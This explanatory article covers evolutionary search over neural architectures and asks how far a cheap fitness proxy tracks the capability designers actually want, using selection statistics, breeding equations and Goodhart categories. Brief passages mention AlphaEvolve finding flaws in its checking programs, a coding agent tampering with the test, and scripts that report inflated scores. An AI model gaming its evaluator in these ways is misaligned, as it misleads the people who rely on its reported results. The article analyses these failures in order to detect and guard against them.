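# Evolutionary search over neural architectures when fitness only loosely tracks the target capability

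## How evolutionary search over neural networks works and what its fitness score stands for

Evolutionary search over neural architectures designs neural networks automatically. A program keeps a collection of designs, tests each one, makes slightly altered copies of those that tested well, and drops others to make room. After thousands of rounds, poor or random designs can turn into good ones without an engineer choosing any of the changes. Researchers have applied the idea to neural networks since at least 1989.

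A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The calculation runs through a series of layers, which contain adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the network on examples, measures the error, and reduces it by moving the weights slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient, which is the direction in which the error grows fastest. Ordinary training doesn't change the network's architecture, which is the number and kind of layers and the way they connect. Someone has to choose the architecture beforehand, and evolutionary search automates that choice.

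Evolutionary search selects networks by a fitness score, which almost never directly measures what the designer wants. The score usually comes from a few minutes of training or from a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. The designer wants a network that does well after weeks of training, or on tasks that nobody has listed yet. How much does the desired ability improve when the score improves? Can selecting on such a score produce general abilities that nobody scored?

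### The loop

A search program needs a written form of each design, called an encoding, that it can alter. *Score Predictor-Assisted Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search*, by Jiang, Xue and Neri, describes the encoding for NASBench-101, a public catalogue of small image-recognition networks. It specifies each design with 26 numbers. Twenty-one are zeros and ones that record which of seven processing steps feeds into which, and the other five name the operations that the middle steps perform. The search can produce a different network by changing one of these numbers.

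Each network design is a candidate, and the current candidates form the population. To evaluate a candidate, the search program builds the network, trains it, and tests it on validation data, which are examples not used in training. The result is the candidate's fitness, the number used to determine which candidates survive and reproduce. Selection picks parents with high fitness. Mutation copies a parent and changes something in the copy. Replacement adds the child to the population and removes another member to keep the size constant. The cycle then repeats.

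### Regularized evolution, step by step

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) at Google introduced a simple, widely used version in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*. It produced the first evolved image classifier to beat hand-made designs. In each cycle, the program draws a few candidates at random from the population and picks the fittest as the parent. It mutates a copy of the parent, trains and tests the result, and adds it to the population. Then it discards the oldest candidate, regardless of its fitness.

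Consider an imaginary search with a population of five networks and a sample size of three. Three numbers encode each network: its number of layers, its units per layer, and a 1 or 0 for whether a shortcut connection skips the middle layers. Fitness is the percentage of validation images that the trained network labels correctly. From oldest to youngest, the networks are A (2, 16, 0) with fitness 61, B (4, 32, 1) with 70, C (4, 16, 1) with 66, D (2, 32, 0) with 58 and E (3, 16, 0) with 64.

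| Cycle | Sample | Parent | Child and its fitness | Discarded | Population afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, E | C | F (5, 16, 1): 69 | A | B, C, D, E, F |
| 2 | B, D, F | B | G (4, 48, 1): 68 | B | C, D, E, F, G |
| 3 | D, E, G | G | H (5, 48, 1): 72 | C | D, E, F, G, H |

Mean fitness has risen from 63.8 to 66.2, and the best candidate now scores 72. The program keeps a record of discarded candidates, so at the end of a run it can return the fittest candidate it has evaluated, even if that candidate was discarded earlier.

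Cycle 2 discards B, the best design so far, because removing candidates by age may protect the search from lucky scores. Training starts from random weights, so the same design can score 70 in one run and 67 in another. If the fittest candidates could stay forever, a design with one lucky score would keep producing children. With a fixed lifespan, a design persists only through its descendants, each of which must score well in its own training run. Real and colleagues offered this explanation as a conjecture, then built an artificial search problem whose only difficulty was a noisy score. Discarding the oldest candidate did better there too.

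Their full-size runs used a population of 100 and a sample of 25. Each run tested 20,000 networks on 450 graphics processors over about seven days. The networks were small, and each trained for only 25 passes through CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. Afterwards the team enlarged the winning design and trained it on ImageNet, a much bigger collection that the search had never used. The enlarged network labelled 83.9% of the test images correctly, a record at the time.

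### What evolution searches and what training learns

Evolution can search over more than layers and connections. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, evolved the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. They started from AdamW, the standard hand-made rule, and mutated it by inserting, deleting or altering single lines of code. The search led to Lion, a shorter rule that needs less memory. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, evolved whole learning programs from basic mathematical operations. Each program had a Setup part that prepares the memory, a Predict part that gives an answer, and a Learn part that adjusts the memory once the right answer is known. Starting from empty programs, the search produced small neural networks that train by gradient descent. Evolution can also search over loss functions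 (the formulas for the error that training reduces) and schedules (how the size of the weight changes varies over a run).

All of these searches have one process inside another. Jiang and colleagues write it as

$$\min_A \; \text{Error}(A, W^*, D_{\text{val}}) \quad \text{where} \quad W^* = \arg\min_W \; \text{Loss}(A, W, D_{\text{train}})$$

The right-hand side is ordinary training, which finds the weights *W* that give a fixed architecture *A* the lowest loss on the training data. The left-hand side is the evolutionary search, which looks among all architectures for the one whose trained network makes the fewest errors on the validation data. Training follows gradients in many small steps, but the outer search has no gradient to follow and gets only one number from each training run, which is why it takes so much computation. In the basic form of the method, a child inherits its parent's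 design but not its trained weights.

### Language models as the source of mutations

Random edits work badly in large spaces of programs. Chen and colleagues tried more than two million random programs on a test that took little compute, and the best was clearly worse than AdamW. Real and colleagues estimated that as few as one in a trillion programs in the AutoML-Zero space are good, even for a trivial task. Selection helps a lot, but most child programs are still of no use.

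A language model, which is a network trained to continue text and code, makes better-informed edits. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that shows such a model two earlier programs in order of score and has it write the next version. An evaluator runs the new program, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score. The stored programs are divided into separate subpopulations, or islands, which keep the search from settling on one idea too soon. The language model itself does not change during the search. With about a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a larger solution to the eight-dimensional cap set problem in combinatorics than any known before.

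FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes its successor, which evolves entire files of hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. One evaluation can take hours. In one example from the paper, a language model rewrites an image classifier. Its prompt contains the code and scores of earlier versions. Its output describes the network as small, increases the number of blocks from three to six, and swaps the optimizer. Random mutation would have needed many separate lucky edits to make the same changes.

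By 2026 the loop was simple enough for one person to run on one graphics processor. In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a coding agent (a language model that can edit and run files) rewrites the training script of a small language model. The script trains the model for five minutes and reports a score. The agent keeps the edit if the score improved and reverts it if not, completing about 100 experiments in a night. In evolutionary terms, the population has shrunk to one. The agent can change the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size and the rest of the training loop, but the data and scoring code are fixed.

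In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version, with several agents reading a shared record of past attempts. Across 1,197 trials on three tasks, the search kept 45 edits, and at least 13% of the proposals concerned the architecture. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) labelled every edit in 121 runs on mathematics and programming problems. The most common kind of edit was retuning a numerical setting. Structural changes were rarer, but each was more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted.

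Evolutionary search is still useful alongside language models. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) had a language model propose networks until its designs stopped improving, then started regularized evolution from the best one. On one image task, adding evolution cut the error from 45% to 39%.

### Why the score is seldom the target

Sometimes fitness measures exactly what the designer wants, such as the size of a cap set or the speed of a matrix multiplication program. With neural networks, the designer usually can't measure the target capability (the ability they want the network to have) during the search, so they use a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target as fitness.

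The most obvious reason to score candidates on a small proxy task is to save compute. Chen and colleagues scored each optimizer with a run of at most 20 minutes on one chip. Their target tasks were more than 10,000 times larger and took days on 512 newer chips. One search evaluated at least 20,000 programs and used about 300 chip-days. If each evaluation had been a full training run of even one day on 512 chips, the same search would have needed over ten million chip-days.

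More money would not solve the rest of the problem, because no single test measures general ability. Ning and colleagues scored their three tasks by prediction loss on web text, CORE (a combined mark over a set of language benchmarks), and the seconds needed to reach 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10. All three measures are sensible, but a recipe could rank first on one and far lower on another. Future uses are even harder to test for, since nobody can score a network on a task that has not come up yet. Fortune (2026) reported Karpathy as saying that agents can search on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate or has a more efficient proxy, "such as training a smaller network". That covers many metrics, but the proxy has to stand for something somebody has already thought to measure.

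### From a cheap score to general capability

Using the fitness score to stand for general capability therefore relies on two assumptions. The first is that the design that scores best after five minutes of training will also perform best after a month, at a thousand times the size. The second, which can fail even when the first holds, is that better full-scale performance on the measured task means greater general capability.

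Karpathy's loop scores candidates in bits per byte (BPB), a language model's prediction loss per byte of text. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\sum_i \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\text{bytes of text}}$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text before seeing it. Lower is better. A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that on average gives each next byte a probability of one half scores 1. The same paper has a proposition that, with equal time on equal hardware, the order of two candidates by BPB reflects "a genuine capability difference". That is too strong. The fixed clock does make the comparison fair for that clock. It also favours designs that learn quickly over designs that would end up better, and Karpathy promises only the best model "for your platform in that time budget". Nor does a lower BPB settle what else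 the model can do.

Gains can also shrink without anything having gone wrong, because the search may improve only one part of a larger process. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announcement reports that AlphaEvolve sped up an important calculation in Google's Gemini models by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

Selection needs much less than an accurate forecast of the target. Drawing three candidates and copying the best requires only that the score put them in the right order, and Jiang and colleagues built a cheap fitness on that principle: it predicts the ranking of networks and ignores their actual error rates. The usual gauge of a proxy is therefore its rank correlation with the target, which says how far two measures put the same candidates in the same order. Take four imaginary networks:

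| Network | Accuracy after a short run | Accuracy after full training |
|---|---|---|
| W | 71 | 90 |
| X | 69 | 93 |
| Y | 66 | 88 |
| Z | 60 | 89 |

Four networks make six pairs. The two columns agree on four of them (W beats Y, W beats Z, X beats Y, X beats Z) and disagree on two (W against X, Y against Z). Kendall's tau, a form of rank correlation, is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. It is 1 when the orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau does not show which pairs disagree. It would be 0.67 if the only pair out of order were W and X, or if it were Y and Z, but only the first error would make the search pick the wrong winner.

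The links can fail in several ways. The simplest is noise. Some candidates score well by luck, and a search that picks the best of thousands will select them. It will also select candidates that happen to suit a particular test set. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from a contest benchmark on private tests, one system's solution to a problem had gained 1,606 rating points, while another system's solution to the same problem had lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

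Bias is a consistent error that averaging repeated measurements does not remove. Real and colleagues suspected that their own runs favored networks that train fast, because these finish early and so get more chances to reproduce, even though fitness depends only on accuracy. Even if a small test ranks candidates correctly at its own scale, their order can change at another scale. Chen and colleagues tracked this with tasks about 500 times larger than those used to compute fitness. In one run, results on the larger tasks began to fall 15% of the way through the search while fitness kept rising, a pattern they call meta-overfitting.

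Exploitation means raising the score through a flaw in the evaluator, as when a script prints a better score than the true one. Ning and colleagues kept all scoring outside the code that the agents could edit for this reason, and AlphaEvolve has found flaws in the programs that check its answers. An objective is deceptive when the intermediate designs on the way to a solution score badly, so selection removes them before they can lead to it. The search for Lion had a mild form of this problem, because each mutation could change only one line while a real improvement might need changes to several. Chen and colleagues therefore let programs contain lines that had no effect yet, so that later mutations could build on them.

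A rank correlation over a random sample of candidates can reveal noise, bias and problems with scale. It will usually miss exploitation, because designs that exploit the proxy are rare until a search starts to favour them. It also doesn't detect deception, because a proxy can rank every finished design correctly and still fail to reward the unfinished designs that lead to the best one.

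## How much of a gain on the proxy carries over to the target

Rank correlation measures how well a proxy orders a random batch of candidates, but a designer running a search needs to know how good the winning candidate will be on the target. In the simplest case, the designer can calculate this from the correlation with one multiplication.

### The best of *n* candidates

Suppose a search draws *n* candidates at random, scores each on the proxy and returns the top scorer. To put proxy and target on the same scale, take each candidate's distance from the population average and divide it by the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average. Call the results *X* for the proxy and *Y* for the target. Suppose also that *X* and *Y* are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve and a plot of one against the other is an oval cloud around a straight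 line. Then for every candidate

$$Y = rX + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\;U$$

where *r* is the correlation between proxy and target, and *U* is another bell-curve quantity, independent of *X*. *U* covers everything that affects the target without affecting the score. Choosing the candidate with the highest *X* gives no information about its *U*, which is therefore zero on average. That leaves

$$\text{expected target value of the winner} = r \times m(n)$$

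where *m*(*n*) is the average value of the largest of *n* draws from a standard bell curve (mean 0, SD 1). The statisticians David and Galambos proved a version for candidates at any rank, which *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates along with a formula for the spread.

There is no exact general formula for *m*(*n*). *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a close approximation for *n* up to 100 million, (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴, which grows very slowly with *n*. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists exact values for small *n* and gives a simple upper bound, √(2 ln *n*).

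| Candidates scored | *m*(*n*) | Target gain at *r* = 0.25 | at *r* = 0.5 | at *r* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.22 | 2.43 | 3.65 |

If the proxy and target correlate at *r* = 0.5, the candidate with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 is expected to be 1.62 SD above average on the target. Searching a million candidates raises this to 2.43 SD, and so does keeping 1,000 candidates and raising the correlation to 0.75. If fully trained networks average 90% accuracy with an SD of one point, gains of 1.62 and 2.43 SD mean accuracies of about 91.6% and 92.4%. For jointly normal measures, Kendall's tau equals (2/π) arcsin *r*, so correlations of 0.5 and 0.75 correspond to taus of 0.33 and 0.54.

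The results of individual searches vary widely around these averages. With *r* = 0.5 and 1,000 candidates, the winner's target value has an SD of 0.88, and about one search in 30 returns a worse-than-average network.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) applies the same model to drug discovery, where laboratories screen huge numbers of molecules with inexpensive tests that only partly predict results in patients. It calculates what share of the molecules that pass a test would work in patients. Over much of the range studied, raising the correlation between the test and results in patients by 0.1 improved that share more than screening ten times as many molecules. When the correlation was very low, extra screening added almost nothing. The tradeoff is similar for networks. Starting from *r* = 0.5 and 1,000 candidates, raising the correlation by 0.1 adds 0.32 SD on the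 target, and screening ten times as many candidates adds 0.31 SD.

A weak proxy can still beat measuring the target directly if it takes little enough compute. Suppose full training takes 1,000 times as much compute as a short run, and the budget covers ten full trainings. Picking the best of ten candidates on the target gains 1.54 SD. With the same compute, we could score 10,000 candidates on the proxy, for which *m*(*n*) is 3.85, so the proxy does better whenever *r* is above 0.40.

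### Many generations

Evolution repeats this selection over many generations, so it can reach designs far better than any in the starting population. Animal and plant breeders have long used a formula for the gain per generation, the breeder's equation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

The selection differential *S* is the average fitness of the chosen parents minus that of the whole population. The response *R* is the change in the population's average fitness from one generation to the next. The heritability *h*² is the share of the parents' advantage that their offspring keep. In a search over networks, it is below 1 partly because a child inherits its parent's design but not its parent's luck in training, and partly because mutation may undo whatever made the parent good.

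The equation covers the trait under selection, which here is the proxy. For the target, breeders use the correlated response, the change in one trait that follows from selecting on another. In the notation of *Genetic Evaluation Weight, Carcass and Stayability in Nellore Females*, a cattle-breeding paper, slightly simplified, it is

$$CR_Y = i \; h_X \; h_Y \; r_A \; \sigma_Y$$

Here *i* is the selection intensity, or *S* measured in standard deviations of the proxy. *h<sub>X</sub>* and *h<sub>Y</sub>* are the square roots of the two heritabilities, σ*<sub>Y</sub>* is the standard deviation of the target, and *r<sub>A</sub>* is the genetic correlation, which is the correlation between the inherited parts of the two traits.

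Suppose the search breeds from the top fifth of each generation, which gives a selection intensity of 1.40, and that the heritability of the proxy, the heritability of the target and the genetic correlation between them are all 0.5. The proxy then rises by 1.40 × 0.5 = 0.70 SD per generation, and the target by 1.40 × 0.707 × 0.707 × 0.5 = 0.35 SD. If these quantities stay constant, ten generations of 100 candidates would raise the average target value by 3.5 SD, more than twice what the best of 1,000 random candidates achieves.

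The genetic correlation can differ a lot from the correlation that a designer would measure by scoring finished networks. *Development of whole-genome prediction models to increase the rate of genetic gain*, a paper on breeding wheatgrass, gives the relationship:

$$r_P = h_X h_Y r_A + e_X e_Y r_E$$

*r<sub>P</sub>* is the measured correlation. The *e* terms are the counterparts of *h* for influences that offspring don't inherit, and *r<sub>E</sub>* is the correlation between those influences. Suppose a designer trains 50 networks for a month and compares each one's accuracy after five minutes with its accuracy at the end. Both measurements come from the same run, so lucky random starting weights can raise both. This increases *r<sub>P</sub>*, but offspring don't benefit because they start from new random weights. The designer can remove the problem by retraining each network from different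 starting weights for the long measurement.

Both breeding formulas assume roughly straight-line relationships. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price derived, does not, because it is a piece of bookkeeping that holds for any population:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\text{E}(w \, \Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here *z* is a candidate's target value, *w* is its number of children, and a bar marks an average over the population. Δ*z* is the average target value of a candidate's children minus the candidate's own. The covariance term is the effect of selection, and the other term is the effect of mutation.

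The four imaginary networks W, X, Y and Z from the previous section rank in that order after a short run and reach 90, 93, 88 and 89% accuracy after full training, an average of 90%. Suppose W and X, which had the best short runs, have two children each and the others have none. The covariance between number of children and accuracy is then 1.5. If mutation makes the average child one point worse than its parent, the mutation term is −1, and the population average rises by half a point to 90.5%. Even when the proxy correlates with the target, the population therefore improves only if selection raises average accuracy by more than mutation lowers it in the same generation.

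### Why the correlation changes during a search

A value of *r* measured at the start of the search applies to the initial population and may not hold for later ones. In *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, Walsh (2016) warns breeders that initial genetic variances predict the response to selection for a few generations but have essentially no predictive power over the long term.

The correlation can weaken simply because it is measured in a narrower group. If *r* is 0.5 among all candidates, it is 0.18 among the top 1% by proxy, because these all have similar scores while their target values still vary widely. Selection still works, since the same top 1% average 1.33 SD above the mean on the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this pattern benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They proved that in the jointly normal case, when the target varies more than the error,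 stricter selection drives the correlation among the top scorers towards zero while their average target value rises without limit.

Other changes do reduce the gain. A score usually adds up several qualities, and a candidate can rank highly by being very strong in one and mediocre in another. Selecting on the sum therefore makes its parts negatively correlated among the survivors, which breeders call the Bulmer effect. In *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling in plant breeding*, within a few cycles, selecting on a combined index made the genetic correlation between traits worse than setting a separate threshold for each trait did. The total gain was about the same either way.

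Selection also uses up variation. Once every candidate has the changes that help both the proxy and the target, those changes can't distinguish candidates. *Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria* points out that no correlated response is left at that point. Any remaining variation in the score comes from something else, and selecting on it may hurt the target.

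The correlation between score and target can change sign during a search, as an invented example shows. Let *A* be the quality of a network's wiring and *B* its speed of early learning, which raises the short-run score but slightly lowers the final result. The score is *A* + *B* and the target is *A* − *B*/2. At first, *A* has variance 4 across candidates, *B* has variance 1, and the two are independent, so the correlation between score and target is 0.76. After some generations, nearly all candidates have good wiring. The variance of *A* has dropped to 0.25 while that of *B* is still 1, and the correlation is now −0.32. The scoring rule has not changed, but a higher score now tends to go with lower final accuracy.

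LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* gives the breeder's equation for two traits. When selection acts only on the proxy, the target's response equals the strength of that selection times the genetic covariance between the two traits, so selecting for a higher proxy lowers the target if the covariance is negative. The covariance can change sign quickly. *Rapid reversal of a potentially constraining genetic covariance* reports a reversal between a leaf trait and flower number within four generations, in one of two selected lines of a wild plant.

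How much of a gain carries over also depends on which trait is selected. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* found that selecting on one of two linked functions often changed the second far more than selecting on the second changed the first, because one function used a subset of the other's instructions.

### The winner's curse and heavy-tailed error

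Top scores are too high on average, even when the scoring method is unbiased. If a candidate's score is its true value plus an error, and both have an SD of one accuracy point, the best of 1,000 candidates will score about 4.6 points above average. About half of that lead is a true advantage, and the rest is luck. This is the winner's curse, which affects any selection on a noisy measure.

The overestimate of a candidate's advantage is easy to correct. If errors follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the true advantage is the observed advantage times the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences, here one half. If the error is equally large for all candidates, the correction shrinks every advantage by the same factor, so the designer gets a realistic forecast but the winner stays the same. If some candidates have noisier scores than others, the correction can also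 change their order.

That reassuring picture depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. In a bell curve, they become rare extremely fast. In a heavy-tailed distribution, their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and now and then one draw is bigger than all the rest together. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how the tail affects selection on score = target + error. The paper is about reward models, the networks that grade a language model's answers during training, but part of it covers what happens when selection keeps everything above a threshold score and that threshold rises.

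Two results have been proved for errors that are independent of the target. If the error's tail is light enough (a bell curve qualifies) and the target has no upper limit, the survivors' average target value grows without limit as selection becomes more extreme. If the error has a heavy tail and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, that average instead returns to the original population's average. A very high proxy score, which is the sum of the target value and the error, can come from two fairly large parts or from one enormous part. With a heavy-tailed error, an enormous error is far more likely, so the survivors are ordinary candidates with enormous errors.

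Strict selection on a proxy can lower the target value even when the two are highly correlated. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes a case where the target lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, which is heavy-tailed. The correlation across all candidates was above 0.9999. As selection got stricter, the average target value first rose and then fell sharply, back to where it had started. At some thresholds, the correlation among the selected candidates was negative, because a poor candidate needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and power-law errors that exceed a higher minimum also tend to exceed it by more. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, with errors of this kind, selecting less than about the top half of candidates can be counterproductive at a correlation of 0.9, as can selecting less than the top 14%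 at 0.99.

Kwa and colleagues' favourable result also requires the error to be independent of the target, and can easily fail otherwise. In their counterexample, the target follows a standard normal distribution. Candidates within one SD of the average get a normally distributed error with an SD of 2, and all others get no error. The score is right on average at every level of the target and has no heavy tail. But as selection becomes stricter, the average target value of the selected candidates falls to zero, the population mean, because only middling candidates can get a very high score by luck. Something similar could happen in an architecture search if unstable training made the scores of mediocre designs vary more than those of good ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which the target value falls without limit because the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors.

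### A flaw in one candidate out of 10,000

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so an accuracy score strictly has no heavy tail. But if networks average 90% with a standard deviation of one point, a single bug could give a network a perfect score, 10 standard deviations above the average.

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 has a flaw that adds 10 SD to its score and nothing to its target value. The rest follow the jointly normal model with *r* = 0.5. A flawed candidate always outscores the sound ones, since the best of 100,000 normal scores is only about 4.4 SD above average.

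| Candidates in the search | Chance that at least one is flawed | Expected target gain without the flaw | Expected target gain with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.93 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 2.19 | 0.75 |

A search of 100,000 candidates almost always includes flawed ones, while a search of 100 almost never does, so the larger search returns a worse network despite using a thousand times the compute. It still produces some gain because it picks the best-scoring of about ten flawed candidates. In effect, the flaw makes the search 10,000 times smaller, so a search of ten million candidates would include about 1,000 flawed ones and bring the expected gain back to 1.62, the same as for 1,000 sound candidates.

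The usual check would miss the flaw, which lowers the correlation across the whole population only from 0.500 to 0.498. A random sample of 200 candidates has a 2% chance of containing at least one flawed network.

Inheritance makes the problem worse. In regularized evolution with a population of 100 and samples of 25, a flawed candidate wins nearly every sample it is in, and so do its children if mutation leaves the flaw intact. Together they would make up most of the population before the original was old enough for the program to discard.

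### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such breakdowns into four kinds by cause.

| Effect | What causes it | Example in a search over networks |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects on its error | A network wins through a lucky training run |
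| Extremal | Selection reaches candidates for which the old relationship no longer holds | Above a certain score, most candidates have a bug |
| Causal | An intervention changes the proxy by a route that bypasses the target | An edit speeds up the first five minutes of training and does nothing for the final result |
| Adversarial | Another agent with goals of its own exploits the proxy | A coding agent that proposes edits tampers with the test |

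The winner's curse is a regressional effect. Independent heavy-tailed error is also regressional, since the search again selects on error, but the outcome is much worse than in Manheim and Garrabrant's model, which assumes normal error. The flaw in one candidate out of 10,000 is extremal, because proxy and target are correlated at ordinary scores but diverge at very high ones. Changes in the ranking of candidates at larger scale are also extremal, as are correlations that reverse once the population has moved. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional effects as the easiest to overcome, using the kind of statistical correction described above, and extremal effects as harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour is sharp.

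Causal effects arise when the search changes candidates rather than choosing among existing ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from reward models. Long answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model that has learned to favour length will then select longer answers that are no better. Every mutation of a network is an intervention, whereas picking one from a fixed catalogue is not. A language model that reads past scores before writing an edit can directly target any feature that correlates with high scores.

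Plain regularized evolution has no adversarial effects, because its random mutations have no goals. Gao and colleagues did not expect any in their experiments either, because they judged their models too weak for adversarial strategies. That judgement was about 2022 models, so it isn't a reliable guide to a search in which a capable coding agent writes the mutations.

Deception, in which useful intermediate designs score badly, is outside this scheme, which covers only breakdowns in the link between proxy and target.

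### When a weak proxy is enough

A correlation of 0.5, or even 0.3, between proxy and target can support large gains under certain conditions. The correlation has to be positive in the population the search is currently selecting from, and it has to come from differences that children inherit. Very large errors in the proxy must be rarer than very large true differences, and those errors must not be concentrated among mediocre or bad candidates. The gain per generation also has to exceed the damage from mutation.

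The correlation *r* is the easiest to measure. It can be estimated by fully training a random sample of candidates, but small samples give poor estimates. With 30 networks and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73. The expected gain is proportional to *r*, so the designer would know the gain only to within a factor of about four. Scoring the same designs several times from different random starts shows how much of the error is noise, which averaging can reduce. Comparing parents with their children on both the proxy and the target shows how much of the advantage on each is heritable.

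The correlation between proxy and target can change so much during a search that measuring it once at the start is not enough. The designer can repeat the measurement on the current population every few generations, and should include both the top scorers and a random sample. If a plot of target against score flattens or turns down at the top, that is the most direct warning that gains on the proxy have stopped carrying over. Chen and colleagues used larger test tasks to check for this in the search for Lion.

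The tails of a score distribution require a separate test. Kwa and colleagues compared the scores from two reward models with the values a bell curve would produce, and used the Hill estimator, which estimates how slowly a tail thins out from its largest values. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. Because random samples rarely contain extreme cases, the team also ran an optimizer to search for inputs with very high scores, but it found only modest scores. A network designer can likewise run a search purely to raise the score and then inspect the highest-scoring networks by hand.

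Light tails alone don't guarantee that a gain on the proxy carries over to the target. Gao and colleagues found that pushing a reward model's score too far lowered true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true quality were not independent. The plots of score against target are therefore useful even when the tails look light.

A weak proxy is also far more useful for shortlisting candidates than for making the final choice. With 10,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.5 between proxy and target, the top scorer is on average 1.93 SD above the mean on the target. Fully training the 100 best scorers and keeping the one that does best on the target raises the expected gain to about 3.5 SD, close to the 3.85 SD that a perfect proxy would give. Fully training 100 random candidates would give 2.51 SD. The second stage helps because full training measures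 the target itself. Scannell and Bosley found that adding a second test can even make the final selection worse if it agrees closely with the first test and only weakly with the target, so a slightly longer short run may be a poor second stage. Full training also exposes rare flaws in the proxy, since a network that reaches the top 100 with a spurious score of 100% will turn out to be ordinary on the target.

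## Scoring networks without training each one

A search can test far more candidates if it doesn't have to train each one. Weight sharing trains a single large network that contains every candidate, then tests each candidate as a part of that network. Zero-cost proxies compute a number from an untrained network, usually in under a second. Learned surrogates predict a network's accuracy from a description of its design. In the best-of-*n* formula, all three methods raise *n* and lower *r*.

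Measuring *r* requires training the networks fully. Several groups have done this once for a whole search space and published the results, so other researchers can look up a network's accuracy instead of training it. *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (Ning, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes the most common of these benchmarks. NAS-Bench-101 covers about 423,000 image classifiers and NAS-Bench-201 covers 15,625. In both, each network is a stack of copies of a small module, and the wiring inside the module varies between networks. NAS-Bench-301 covers the DARTS space, which has over 10¹⁸ designs. Nobody can train that many, so its "true" accuracies are predictions from a model fitted to about 60,000 trained networks.

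Some studies report Kendall's tau and others report Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. Spearman's is usually larger. For example, AZ-NAS, a score discussed below, has a Spearman correlation of 0.90 and a tau of 0.72 on the same networks.

### Weight sharing

The large network, or supernet, has every permitted operation at every position, and a candidate is one path through it. At each training step, the program picks a random candidate, runs a batch of images along its path and updates the weights there. Candidates share weights wherever their paths overlap. After training, the program scores a candidate by running validation images along its path. The search takes about one long training run plus many quick tests.

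The shared weights are a compromise, since each candidate would have learned different ones if trained alone. The quality of the ranking therefore varies with the search space. *Efficient Evaluation Methods for Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, lists rank correlations (tau) for one weight-sharing method of 0.45 on NAS-Bench-101, 0.74 on NAS-Bench-201 and 0.55 on NAS-Bench-301.

Ning, Tang and colleagues found that large networks score too low early in supernet training because they learn more slowly, and that longer training reduces this bias. They also found that duplicate descriptions distort the scores. The 15,625 descriptions in NAS-Bench-201 correspond to only 6,466 distinct networks, and one very simple network has 31 descriptions. Random sampling trains it 31 times as often as a network with one description, so the supernet's weights suit it unusually well and it scores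 too high. When the team sampled each distinct network equally often, the share of the highest-scoring 5% of networks that were truly in the top 5% rose from 21% to 47%.

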